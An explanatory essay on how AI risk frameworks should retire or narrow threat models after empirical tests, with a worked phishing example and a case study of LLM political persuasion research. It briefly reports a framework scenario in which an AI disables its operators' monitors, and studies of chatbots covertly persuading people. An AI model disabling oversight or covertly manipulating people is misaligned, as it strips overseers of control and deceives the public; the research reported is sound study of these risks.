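# How to retire AI threat models that fail empirical tests

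## What a threat model is and what retiring one means

In work on AI risk, a threat model is a description of how something an AI system can do could lead to harm, including who acts, what the AI contributes, and what happens as a result. For example, a person with little scientific training could use a chatbot to get through the laboratory steps that would otherwise stop them, then release a pathogen. The claim that "AI is bad for biosecurity" is not a threat model because it does not include an actor or any steps.

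AI developers took threat modeling from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might help someone bring it about, or start from what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. The Forum thinks good work usually combines the two. The actor in a threat model is normally a person or a group, though Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also has scenarios in which an AI system disables the monitors its operators rely on.

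### The other terms

A link is one step in the path. In the pathogen example, one link is the claim that the chatbot's advice lets a novice complete a procedure they would otherwise botch. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point to an earlier use of this approach in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose engineers broke a nuclear accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. They also warn that the method transfers badly to AI, since nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail. Still, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) attempts a version of it for six commonly discussed risks, tracing each step by step from the first hazard to the final harm.

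Researchers can test one link in the path without testing the others, but the path needs all of them. One company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes its scenarios as covering "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway". If a model cannot supply a part that really is essential, the path is blocked. Even if the model can supply it, the other links need their own evidence, and some have little to do with the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) criticizes capability tests because they often miss how attackers behave and which targets they choose.

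A risk framework is a written policy that lists which AI risks a company tests for and what safeguards follow from the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets conditions on releasing models that become too capable in any of the three. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published such a policy in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

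Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had. If 30 in 100 novices complete a laboratory protocol with a search engine, and 40 in 100 complete it with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is ten percentage points. Marginal risk is the harm that AI adds beyond what existing tools make possible. A chatbot that repeats a textbook's account of a toxin adds very little marginal risk, because anyone can read the textbook.

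Both ideas depend on a baseline, and developers choose different ones. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A developer can instead compare a new model with whatever is on the market that month, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that this may let risk rise gradually. If five rival chatbots already give a novice the same help, a sixth adds almost no marginal risk, however dangerous the six are together. A threat model can therefore appear to fail only because the baseline changed.

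A null result is a test result that shows no statistically clear effect. If twenty novices take part in a trial and the chatbot group does a little better, but by no more than luck could explain, that is a null result. It does not show that the chatbot is useless. The chatbot may have no effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. The biologist Lewis Halsey explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* (2025) that the usual significance test assumes there is no effect, so it can produce evidence against that assumption but not for it. According to Halsey, about half of scientific papers wrongly report a non-significant result as the absence of an effect.

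### What depends on a threat model

Under its framework, OpenAI maintains a threat model for each category and uses it to set thresholds, the levels of capability at which the danger would rise. It then builds tests to show when a model is near a threshold and prepares safeguards for models that cross it. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with those 2021 tools. OpenAI must then have misuse protections and tighter security in place before releasing the model outside the company.

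Much of the industry relies on that same threat model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the published frameworks mostly contain slight variations on one question, whether an AI system significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The tests had not shown that the models gave such help, but the threat was severe enough for the companies to act on the possibility.

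Threat models also shape research priorities. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because it expects the worst biological attacks to be more severe, and within its nuclear and radiological category it prioritizes nuclear work for the same reason. Laws have begun to rely on threat models too. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call for developers of the most advanced models to assess large-scale risks, and the EU's accompanying Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code does not define that term, so the assessment depends heavily on which scenarios a company writes down.

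Retiring a threat model means no longer basing tests and safeguards on it, while keeping a record of the reasons and the conditions for reopening it. Downgrading one is a milder step in which the keeper of the framework lowers the estimated risk, narrows the scope, or relaxes some of the safeguards. Companies already allow for such changes. Meta states that it may remove outcomes or scenarios that no longer meet its criteria, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all published second-generation frameworks in which the list of risks was open to revision. The companies have not settled how much evidence a removal needs.

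### Two errors and who pays for them

Whoever maintains a framework can err by keeping a scenario that is no longer credible or by dropping one that still is. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that do not work if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

A developer that keeps a threat model it should have retired pays for the tests and may lose customers to a less cautious rival while they run. Users are affected too. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the capabilities useful for drug discovery lie close to those that could help someone make a weapon, so a filter meant to stop weapon-makers will sometimes block pharmacologists. Researchers also lose time. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* describes this problem in trials of short counselling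 sessions for drinkers, where scientists who properly decline to read a null result as proof of no effect may go on searching for an effect that does not exist. Few people test AI systems for a living, and work on a threat model that should have been retired takes time they could spend on another one.

Dropping a scenario that could still happen hurts the developer much less, at least at first, because most victims of an attack are people who never used the product and had no say in the framework. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure, in which companies have less reason to spend money preventing harm that is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace.

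A company that keeps a scenario it should have retired can drop it next year, having wasted a year of testing. If it retires a scenario that poses a real threat, it may learn of the mistake only when people get hurt. This is a strong reason to lean towards keeping scenarios whose harms would be sudden and irreversible, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that a risk can belong in a framework even if it is unlikely. Without some limit, though, this reasoning would stop anyone from retiring a scenario with a large enough death toll, whatever the tests found, and the list would only grow. How far a company leans towards keeping a scenario should also depend on the harm, because missing a pandemic is a bigger error than raising a false alarm about campaign advertising.

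### Three fears that met a test

Critics of political microtargeting feared that language models would write each voter a message tailored to their personal data, and so move votes on a scale no human campaign could manage. In May 2023 Senator Josh Hawley asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether organisations could use such models to steer voters, and Altman said the possibility worried him. Soon afterwards Archon Fung and Lawrence Lessig imagined an automated campaign machine called Clogger in their essay *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, which Truthdig and Scientific American both reprinted. Later experiments gave evidence against one part of this threat model, the assumption that tailoring messages to each voter would make them more persuasive.

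Fear of deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings or images of real people, peaked before the 2024 elections in India, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Many commentators expected deepfakes to deceive enough voters that they could decide a result. Researchers later found evidence against this forecast of disaster, but it is harder to say what their findings imply for later elections.

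Some people feared that chatbots would give unskilled people the know-how they lacked to make biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised this concern before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. According to The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), he said that AI tools could already fill in some of the steps that search engines and textbooks leave out, but could not yet help anyone build a weapon. He called the danger "medium-term". Early trials went against a narrower claim than his, that the chatbots available at the time gave a clear advantage.

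### Four meanings of "the threat model failed"

People who say that a threat model has failed may mean any of four things, and the right response depends on which.

People who retire a threat model may mean that the harm is impossible, but tests hardly ever show this. OpenAI's reasoning about nuclear weapons comes fairly close: the necessary expertise is classified, and a builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply. Even so, OpenAI only moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks it tracks most closely to its "Research Categories", a group of risks that it continues to study and may promote later.

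Or they may mean that this path fails, while other paths to the same harm stay open. Meta lists two scenarios under a single outcome, the spread of medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one, small groups learn to carry out complex laboratory work. In the other, they find ways to make an otherwise weak attack do more damage. A trial showing that novices cannot learn the laboratory work from a chatbot would rule out the first scenario but provide no evidence about the second. Similarly, if tailoring election messages to individual voters turns out to add little, an AI system might still write one very persuasive message for everybody.

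A path can also fail only with the models tested. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. It expected this to change soon, and said it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. By the end of that year, companies were adding the safeguards that Bengio and colleagues describe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports a similar change in the biology studies, from no significant uplift in 2024 to uneven uplift confined to certain stages. The keeper of a threat model should record such a result with the model's name and the date, because a summary such as "chatbots do not help novices" omits the most important information.

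The remaining possibility is that the harm is real but belongs under another policy. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and promised not to release a model whose risk in any of these categories stayed above "medium" after safeguards. It dropped persuasion from the 2025 version, saying that it did not fit the company's criteria, which reserve the framework for severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI still forbids people to use its products to manipulate political views and still investigates influence operations, but under other policies. It cited no experiment showing that AI fails to persuade, so the removal is not evidence about whether AI can persuade. Anyone who cares about the harm has to check whether those other policies come with tests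 and with someone obliged to act on the results.

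## Stating a scenario so that evidence can count against it

We can tell how a threat model failed only if its author first wrote down a claim specific enough for evidence to contradict. Many fears about AI are never stated that specifically. One example is the worry that AI will make phishing (the use of fake messages to trick people out of passwords or money) much worse. A rise in losses next year would seem to confirm this worry, even though losses might have risen anyway, and a fall wouldn't refute it, because the increase could still come later.

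The following version, in which every detail is invented, could fail a test. During 2027, gangs of fewer than ten people will use a chatbot that anyone can rent to write personalised emails to staff at mid-sized companies. They will commit twice as many thefts per million emails as they would with the generic templates they use now, because recipients will click on the personalised emails twice as often. If AI-written emails raise the click rate by less than two percentage points in a 2027 trial, that result would count against the claim.

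These details make it harder to explain away evidence against the claim. If the claim did not name small gangs, someone could answer a disappointing trial by pointing to intelligence agencies, which have other methods and far more money. Without the templates as a comparison, every theft that involved a chatbot would seem to support the claim, and without a date, someone could always say that the prediction had yet to come true. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, and leaves anthrax and state weapons programmes for separate analysis.

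When stating a scenario, people most often leave out an observation that would be surprising if the claim were true. Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, credits Karl Popper with the view that intellectual honesty means specifying the conditions under which one would give up a position. A rise in police reports of phishing would not work, because it is equally consistent with the claim and with chatbots making no difference while more victims come forward.

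### Multiplying the links

If a path to harm needs every one of its links, the probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of the links:

P(harm) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₁ and L₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the probability that the second link holds when the first does. This matters because links are often correlated. Suppose half of all gangs can write a convincing email and half can launder money. If the two skills were unrelated, a quarter of gangs could do both, but if the same gangs have both skills, half could.

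Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain like this to work out who would be most likely to cause a biological release. They assumed that the steps are independent, that an actor's chance of completing each one rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, and that weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones. An actor with probability p of completing each of n equally hard steps then completes them all with probability pⁿ.

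Suppose, for illustration, that a state laboratory succeeds at each step 90% of the time and an amateur 50% of the time, and that there are a hundred amateurs for every laboratory. With ten steps, the laboratory has about a 35% chance of finishing and each amateur about 0.1%, so the laboratory is a more likely culprit than all hundred amateurs combined. With two steps, the laboratory's chance rises to 81%, but about 25 of the amateurs would succeed. Sandberg and Nelson found the same reversal in their model as the number of steps fell. They also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one most limits what an actor can achieve.

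That last result helps us decide what to test. An AI system that raises the probability of one step from 90% to 100% raises the probability of the whole scenario by only a ninth, while one that raises a step from 1% to 50% makes the scenario fifty times as likely. We therefore learn little about the risk from evidence that a chatbot helps with the easy steps.

The formula is easy to abuse, though. Ten links at 80% each give a total of about 11%, so anyone who wants a small number can get one by splitting the path into more steps, each with a reasonable-sounding probability. A link should have its own term only if some evidence could bear on it separately. The formula also leaves out second attempts, which a patient attacker will make, and other routes to the same harm, which need their own chains. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found a related problem in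 a 2006 government assessment of bioterrorism. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by multiplying scenario probabilities by consequences, so the rankings depended on the assumptions behind each of its many steps. The product is best used to find out which link people disagree about, and GovAI gives the same reason for putting numbers on a scenario at all.

### The phishing claim in numbers

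The table gives invented probabilities for one email, each conditional on the links above it.

| Link | Template | AI-written | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the inbox | 20% | 20% | Send both kinds to test mailboxes |
| The recipient clicks | 5% | 10% | Run a randomised trial with a willing employer |
| The recipient types in a password | 40% | 40% | Add a dummy login page to the trial |
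| The gang turns the password into money | 5% | 5% | Study bank and police records |
| **All four** | **0.02%** | **0.04%** | |

A million template emails lead to 200 thefts and a million AI-written ones to 400. The marginal risk is the difference, 200 thefts.

Halving any link halves the total, but the effect on the marginal risk depends on which link it is. Suppose better filters let through 10% of all emails instead of 20%. The AI-written emails now cause 200 thefts and the templates 100, so the chatbot still doubles the harm and adds 100 thefts. Suppose instead that the filters stay the same and a trial finds that people click on 5% of the AI-written emails, not 10%. The AI-written emails again cause 200 thefts, but so do the templates. Only this finding counts against the threat model, because it means the chatbot adds no thefts.

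The inbox link is the easiest to test. A researcher can open some mailboxes with the big email providers, send both kinds of email to them and count what arrives, so no employees are needed. This test alone could refute the claim. If filters let through only 10% of the AI-written emails but 20% of the templates, the chatbot's advantage would be gone before anyone clicked. The click link is harder to test because it requires a willing employer and thousands of staff, but the claim depends on it most. The last link is the hardest to study, because nobody can run an experiment in which real gangs steal money.

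None of these tests covers the number of emails. If the chatbot also lets each gang send three times as many, thefts triple even if the emails are no more convincing. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which models nine cyberattack scenarios chosen with four cybersecurity experts, accounts for volume by multiplying how often attacks happen, how likely each is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. It then splits frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, which separates an AI system that creates new criminals from one that lets existing criminals attack more often. For the phishing claim, an increase in volume would need its own threat model.

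### Comparing with what exists already

The table has a template column because the same emails would cause thefts without any chatbot. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a six-step procedure for this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wrote it for open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) anyone can download, but most of it applies to any model.

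The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then estimates how much of the harm already happens without open models. Next, the analyst lists existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law, and only then looks for evidence of marginal risk. The last steps are to judge how easily defenders could adapt to the new risk and to write down the uncertainties and assumptions. In the phishing example, the existing risk is the 200 thefts from templates, and the existing defence is a filter that stops four emails in five. Kapoor and colleagues note that such filters detect targeted phishing whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Filter companies could also adapt, perhaps by training on AI-written emails, which is another reason to put a date on the claim.

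Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of targeted phishing, for example, covered neither existing defences nor evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues argue that these studies do not show on their own that open models add risk, though they do not call the studies wrong. The gaps are also not evidence that open models add no risk.

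The procedure does not always make a risk look small. Kapoor and colleagues tried it on two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because attackers had long had such tools and partly because defenders could use AI too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open models let people without any skill make images of a particular person and the defences were weak. The first judgement dates from February 2024 and states its assumption that defenders will keep better access to the best tools than attackers have, so others can check whether that assumption still holds.

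Kapoor and colleagues admit that their procedure cannot reveal risks nobody has thought of, and that it does not weigh a model's risks against its benefits. The procedure alone therefore cannot determine how much extra harm is too much.

### The smallest effect that matters

A trial of the phishing emails will almost never find a difference of exactly zero, so someone has to set the smallest effect that matters, which is the effect size below which the threat would not justify its safeguards.

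The chain can help to set the threshold. In the example, each extra percentage point on the click rate leads to 40 more thefts per million emails. At an average loss of $5,000 per theft, that comes to $200,000. Suppose a safeguard, such as identity checks on the chatbot's users, would prevent all the extra thefts and would cost $400,000 over the same million emails. It is worth having only if the chatbot adds at least two percentage points, which is why the original claim used that threshold.

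The keeper of the framework needs to set this number before the trial because almost everyone will be tempted to change it afterwards. Someone who has warned about phishing for years may decide that a gain of one point is alarming, while a company that sells the chatbot may decide that a gain of three is trivial. Both could make a decent argument, but nobody could tell whether they would have made it before seeing the result.

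Fixing the threshold makes a null result easier to interpret. Trials usually report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effect sizes that fit the data. If the interval for the gain in clicks runs from -0.5 to 1 point, it excludes the two-point threshold, so the claim of an effect that large has failed. An interval from -1 to 4 points is also a null result, but it includes effects well above the threshold, so the trial was probably too small to decide anything. If the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.2 points, the chatbot makes emails more convincing, but not by enough to justify the safeguard.

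*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used such a threshold to test whether users adopt a chatbot's political leanings. The researchers asked 1,523 Americans to support or oppose proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Most participants first discussed the proposal with a language model for three minutes, while the rest answered without a chat. The researchers had picked models whose earlier answers on that topic leaned conservative or liberal. Some models had hidden instructions to argue for a side, while others only had to stay on topic and behave naturally.

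Before collecting data, Aldahoul and colleagues registered the smallest effect they would treat as meaningful, an odds ratio of 1.25 in each direction. An odds ratio of 1.25 would raise an even chance of taking the conservative side to about 56%. They compared conservative-leaning models with liberal-leaning ones, which should push people in opposite directions, so the threshold for the comparison was about 1.56. For models behaving naturally, the odds ratio was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.17. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so this is a null result, and the whole interval lies below 1.56.

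They also recruited people in waves of 500, up to a planned maximum of 2,000, and allowed themselves to stop early only if the effect they were looking for had become unlikely to appear. That happened at about 1,500 people. The rule prevented them from stopping early on a promising result that was due to chance.

The threshold is open to argument. A move from 50% to 56% is large for politics. Campaign research cited in Aldahoul et al. found that an average advertisement shifts voting intentions by between 0.8 and 2.3 points. The interval is tighter than the threshold required, but it still contains an odds ratio of 1.04, which would move a person from 50% to 51%. Anyone who worries about very close elections could reasonably say that one point matters. For them this study leaves the question open, but because the threshold is explicit, they can see exactly where they disagree.

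### Why a failed prediction does not name the culprit

Suppose the phishing trial takes place and people click on 5% of each kind of email. This could be because AI does not make phishing more convincing. It could also be because the researchers used an older model than the gangs do, personalised the emails with only a name and a job title, or ran the trial a week after the employer had given a course on phishing. The prediction assumed that none of these conditions held, and the result does not show which assumption, if any, was wrong.

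Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American logician Willard Van Orman Quine. Duhem's example, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, was Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In the nineteenth century Foucault found that it travels more slowly, and some physicists concluded that light could not consist of particles. Duhem objected that the prediction also relied on assumptions about the forces acting on the particles, so a physicist could change those assumptions and still hold that light consists of particles. More generally, if a hypothesis and its background assumptions together imply an observation that does not occur, at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not determine which.

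Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the patient apart, unlike a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel separately. A threat model falls between the two. Its links can be tested separately, which is a large part of the reason for writing them down, but each test depends on assumptions of its own, as the phishing trial does.

Researchers can list the assumptions before the trial and build in checks on the ones they trust least. A good check is a condition expected to produce the effect. The phishing researchers could add emails written by a professional who tests companies' defences. If nobody clicks on those either, the most likely explanation is that the trial was faulty or the staff unusually wary, and the result is weak evidence about chatbots. Aldahoul and colleagues included a condition like this. Models with hidden instructions to argue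 for a side moved opinions 10.6 percentage points more than the naturally behaving models did. Their method could therefore detect persuasion, so a faulty method is not a good explanation for the null result.

### Narrowing a claim or rescuing it

Logic always allows the defender of a failed threat model to blame a background assumption, and sometimes the defender will be right. For nearly three centuries after Copernicus argued that the Earth moves round the Sun, astronomers could not find the small shift this implied in the positions of nearby stars. They kept the theory, and in 1838 better telescopes revealed the shift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* discusses this case alongside the orbit of Mercury, which did not quite match Newton's theory. Astronomers knew about the mismatch for decades without giving up on Newton, and this time the theory was wrong. Lakatos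 thought they had been reasonable to wait.

Lakatos judged a revision to a theory by whether the revised theory predicts something new. He called a series of theories progressive if each version predicts facts that the previous one did not, and some of those predictions come true. He called a series degenerating if its defenders respond to each failure only by reinterpreting the theory to fit known facts.

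After the failed phishing trial, a defender might say that AI-written emails beat templates only if the chatbot has read the target's past correspondence. This is an honest narrowing because it makes a new prediction: a gain of at least two points with the correspondence and none without it. Another defender might say that real criminals are better at this than researchers. That could well be true, but as stated it is a rescue, because no trial run by researchers could count against it. This defender could turn it into a narrowing by predicting that reformed fraudsters will write more effective emails with a chatbot than without one.

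The political chat scenario could also be revised after its null result. Aldahoul and colleagues measured opinions straight after one short conversation. They note that people use the same assistant repeatedly, so shifts too small to detect might add up, but they present this as an open question. It would become testable if someone predicted how far apart the opinions of people using two differently leaning assistants would be after, say, two months of daily use.

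Lakatos held that a theory is not falsified until a better one has replaced it, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether he thought people must always wait for a replacement. Someone deciding which AI risks to test for has no reason to wait, because they have a rival explanation from the start, which is that the AI system adds too little to existing tools to matter.

The most common revision to an AI threat model is to say that the next AI model will do what this one could not. Given how fast models improve, this is often reasonable, and it narrows the threat model if it specifies a date, a level of capability and the size of the expected effect. If people have said this about three models in a row and the effect has failed to appear each time, the series of revisions is degenerating in Lakatos's sense. He thought that even a degenerating series could recover,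 which is one reason a retired threat model needs conditions for reopening.

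## Finding which link failed: political microtargeting

Political microtargeting means using data about individual voters to decide which message each one sees. The fear that it could swing elections predates chatbots. It became widespread in March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had acquired the Facebook data of tens of millions of people.

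The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who had built a personality quiz app. About 300,000 people used the app, but it also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Facebook later estimated that it had collected data on up to 87 million people. Kogan predicted their personalities from the pages they had liked. His company then sold data on about 30 million American voters to SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent company. Many people feared that a campaign could now show each voter the advertisement that someone with their personality would find hardest to resist.

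### What the regulator found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated for three years and went through 700 terabytes of data. In the ICO's final letter to Parliament (2020), Commissioner Elizabeth Denham described a fairly ordinary data business. Cambridge Analytica bought most of its data from commercial suppliers and analysed it mainly with free, widely used software. Its models had some success predicting the traits of people in their training data, but Denham thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff doubted the predictions too, and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. The company's advertised total of more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans also looked like an exaggeration.

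Denham concluded that the company had not been involved in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early work on data from the UK Independence Party. She suspected that campaigns had used Kogan's data in the 2016 American election, but could not work out which data had gone into which advertisements.

The letter suggests that Cambridge Analytica was bad at predicting personality, but it does not prove that microtargeting does not work, because the ICO never tested whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote. The ICO had already warned in its 2018 report that "we may never know" whether they did. It did establish a different harm. Several organisations had misused people's data, which would have been wrong even if the advertisements had persuaded nobody. Facebook paid a £500,000 fine, and Alexander Nix, a director of SCL, received a seven-year ban from running companies.

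### Four links

Cambridge Analytica could sort voters into groups, but somebody had to write an advertisement for each group. A language model can write a new message for every voter in seconds. In an example from the University of Oxford (2024), a 28-year-old liberal woman with a degree and no religion would receive a very different message than a religious, conservative 61-year-old man who left education after high school. Fung and Lessig's imagined campaign machine, Clogger, worked this way.

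The fear of political microtargeting can be written as a threat model in which the actor is a campaign or a foreign government and four links must hold. First, the data must predict something useful about the voter. Second, a message tailored to that prediction must persuade better than one written for everybody. Third, the message must reach the voter. Fourth, its effect must last until the vote.

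Only the prediction and tailoring links are specific to microtargeting. Reach and lasting effects matter just as much for a leaflet sent to every house in the country. If either prediction or tailoring fails, the personal data adds nothing, although the campaign may still persuade people by other means.

The ICO's findings are evidence about prediction. Most of the later experiments did not test that link, because they asked participants directly for details such as age and politics. Tailoring therefore had a better chance of working than it would in a real campaign, since the data was correct. If tailoring adds little when it is based on a voter's actual politics, it is unlikely to add more when it is based on a guess.

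### Testing whether tailoring adds persuasion

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested targeting without any AI-written text. They first showed a set of political advertisements to a survey sample and used machine learning to estimate which one worked best on which kind of person. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they then randomly divided more than 5,000 people into four groups: one saw advertisements chosen to suit their characteristics, one saw the advertisement that had tested best overall, one saw advertisements chosen at random, and one was a control group.

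Tappin and colleagues estimated that targeting beat the alternatives by 70% or more on average when all the advertisements were about the same policy. Most of the gain came from immigration, one of the two policies they studied, and the gain was smaller in a second experiment that used targeting to choose which policy to talk about. Matching advertisements to voters on several characteristics worked no better than matching on one, such as party, which goes against the idea that every extra fact about a voter makes a campaign more powerful. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", apparently meaning the version that relies on many characteristics at once.

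The first large test with a language model came a year later. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a web application that put each participant's answers about their background and politics into a prompt for GPT-4, which wrote a message for that person on the spot. The experiment had 8,587 participants. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, and messages GPT-4 wrote without the data moved it by 6.20 points, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.226).

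A rough calculation from the null result's P value gives a 95% confidence interval of about -3.6 to 0.8 points for the benefit of tailoring. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but a benefit of two or three points would be hard to reconcile with the data.

Two other experiments seemed to show the opposite. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents personal information about the participant. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than the human debaters 64% of the time. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky tested Cambridge Analytica's original idea of matching advertisements to personality, and found that matched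 ones were more effective than unmatched ones.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports the largest test. Almost 77,000 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The experiments varied the model, its training, its instructions and its access to personal data, so the researchers could compare tailoring with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

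The experiments tested three kinds of tailoring. The simplest put the participant's opinion and their explanation of it into the model's instructions. Another trained the model on conversations labelled with those details and nine facts about the person, such as age and party. The most elaborate used a second model, trained on the same data, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. Together these methods added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

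| Change to the model | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Adding personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Training small and large open models to choose persuasive replies | 2.32 |
| Using a later version of GPT-4o, with different final training | 3.50 |

Personal data had an effect, since the interval excludes zero, but it was small. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounted for about a twentieth of the total. Switching between two versions of GPT-4o made about eight times as much difference.

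### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared different things. Salvi and colleagues' best-known result compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4. Testing the tailoring link requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. Without the data, GPT-4 also did somewhat better than the humans, but by an amount that chance could explain. A clear advantage over humans with the data and an unclear one without it do not show that the data made a difference, because the two GPT-4 conditions may not differ from each other. With 900 people spread over several conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference or exaggerated one.

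The two findings also look much further apart than they are because the 70% gain is relative, while the 0.43 points is an absolute difference. An ordinary campaign advertisement shifts people's voting intentions by only a point or two, and 70% of that is roughly one point. Participants in Tappin and colleagues' survey were paid to watch the advertisements, which may have made the effects larger than that, so the two findings do not match exactly.

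A real difference remains, and it may depend on the issue. Arguments for immigration that appeal to conservatives may put off liberals, in which case choosing the right argument matters a lot. On many other issues, the same evidence could work for nearly everyone. The difference may also arise because Tappin and colleagues knew from their first survey how similar people had reacted, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts relied on GPT-4 to predict what a person of a given age and party would like. This cannot fully explain the difference, because the most elaborate method in the *Levers* experiments also used people's reactions and still added less than a point.

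Even a chatbot with no personal data adapts to a voter during a conversation, because it responds to what the voter writes. If someone says they are worried about hospital waiting times, they will get an argument about hospitals. The *Levers* experiments therefore show that a file of personal data adds little to a conversation, but they don't show that adapting to a person adds little. Hackenburg and Margetts avoided this problem by using single messages that nobody could reply to, and they also found no clear benefit from personal data.

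None of these experiments gave a model what a personal assistant might learn about its user in a year, such as their health worries, their debts and the arguments that have changed their mind. There is also no good test of tailoring among people who do not know they are in an experiment. University of Zurich researchers came closest when they ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum between November 2024 and March 2025 and profiled some of the users the accounts argued with. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that moderators and users objected, Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers' preprint was removed from circulation. We can learn more from this episode about research ethics than about how much the profiling added.

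### Conversation persuades without the data

The threat model is not close to retirement, because AI can persuade voters without tailoring, as the models did in the same experiments. *Levers* compared a conversation with a 200-word message by the same model and found the conversation 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5.

Lin and colleagues found something similar with real candidates, in a study published in Nature in 2025. They assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in their country's election. In the American experiments, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost, including among Trump supporters, who came to see Kamala Harris more favourably. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But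 don't panic, yet* that the chatbots had more effect than traditional video advertisements, and that relevant facts and evidence seemed to account for most of the effect.

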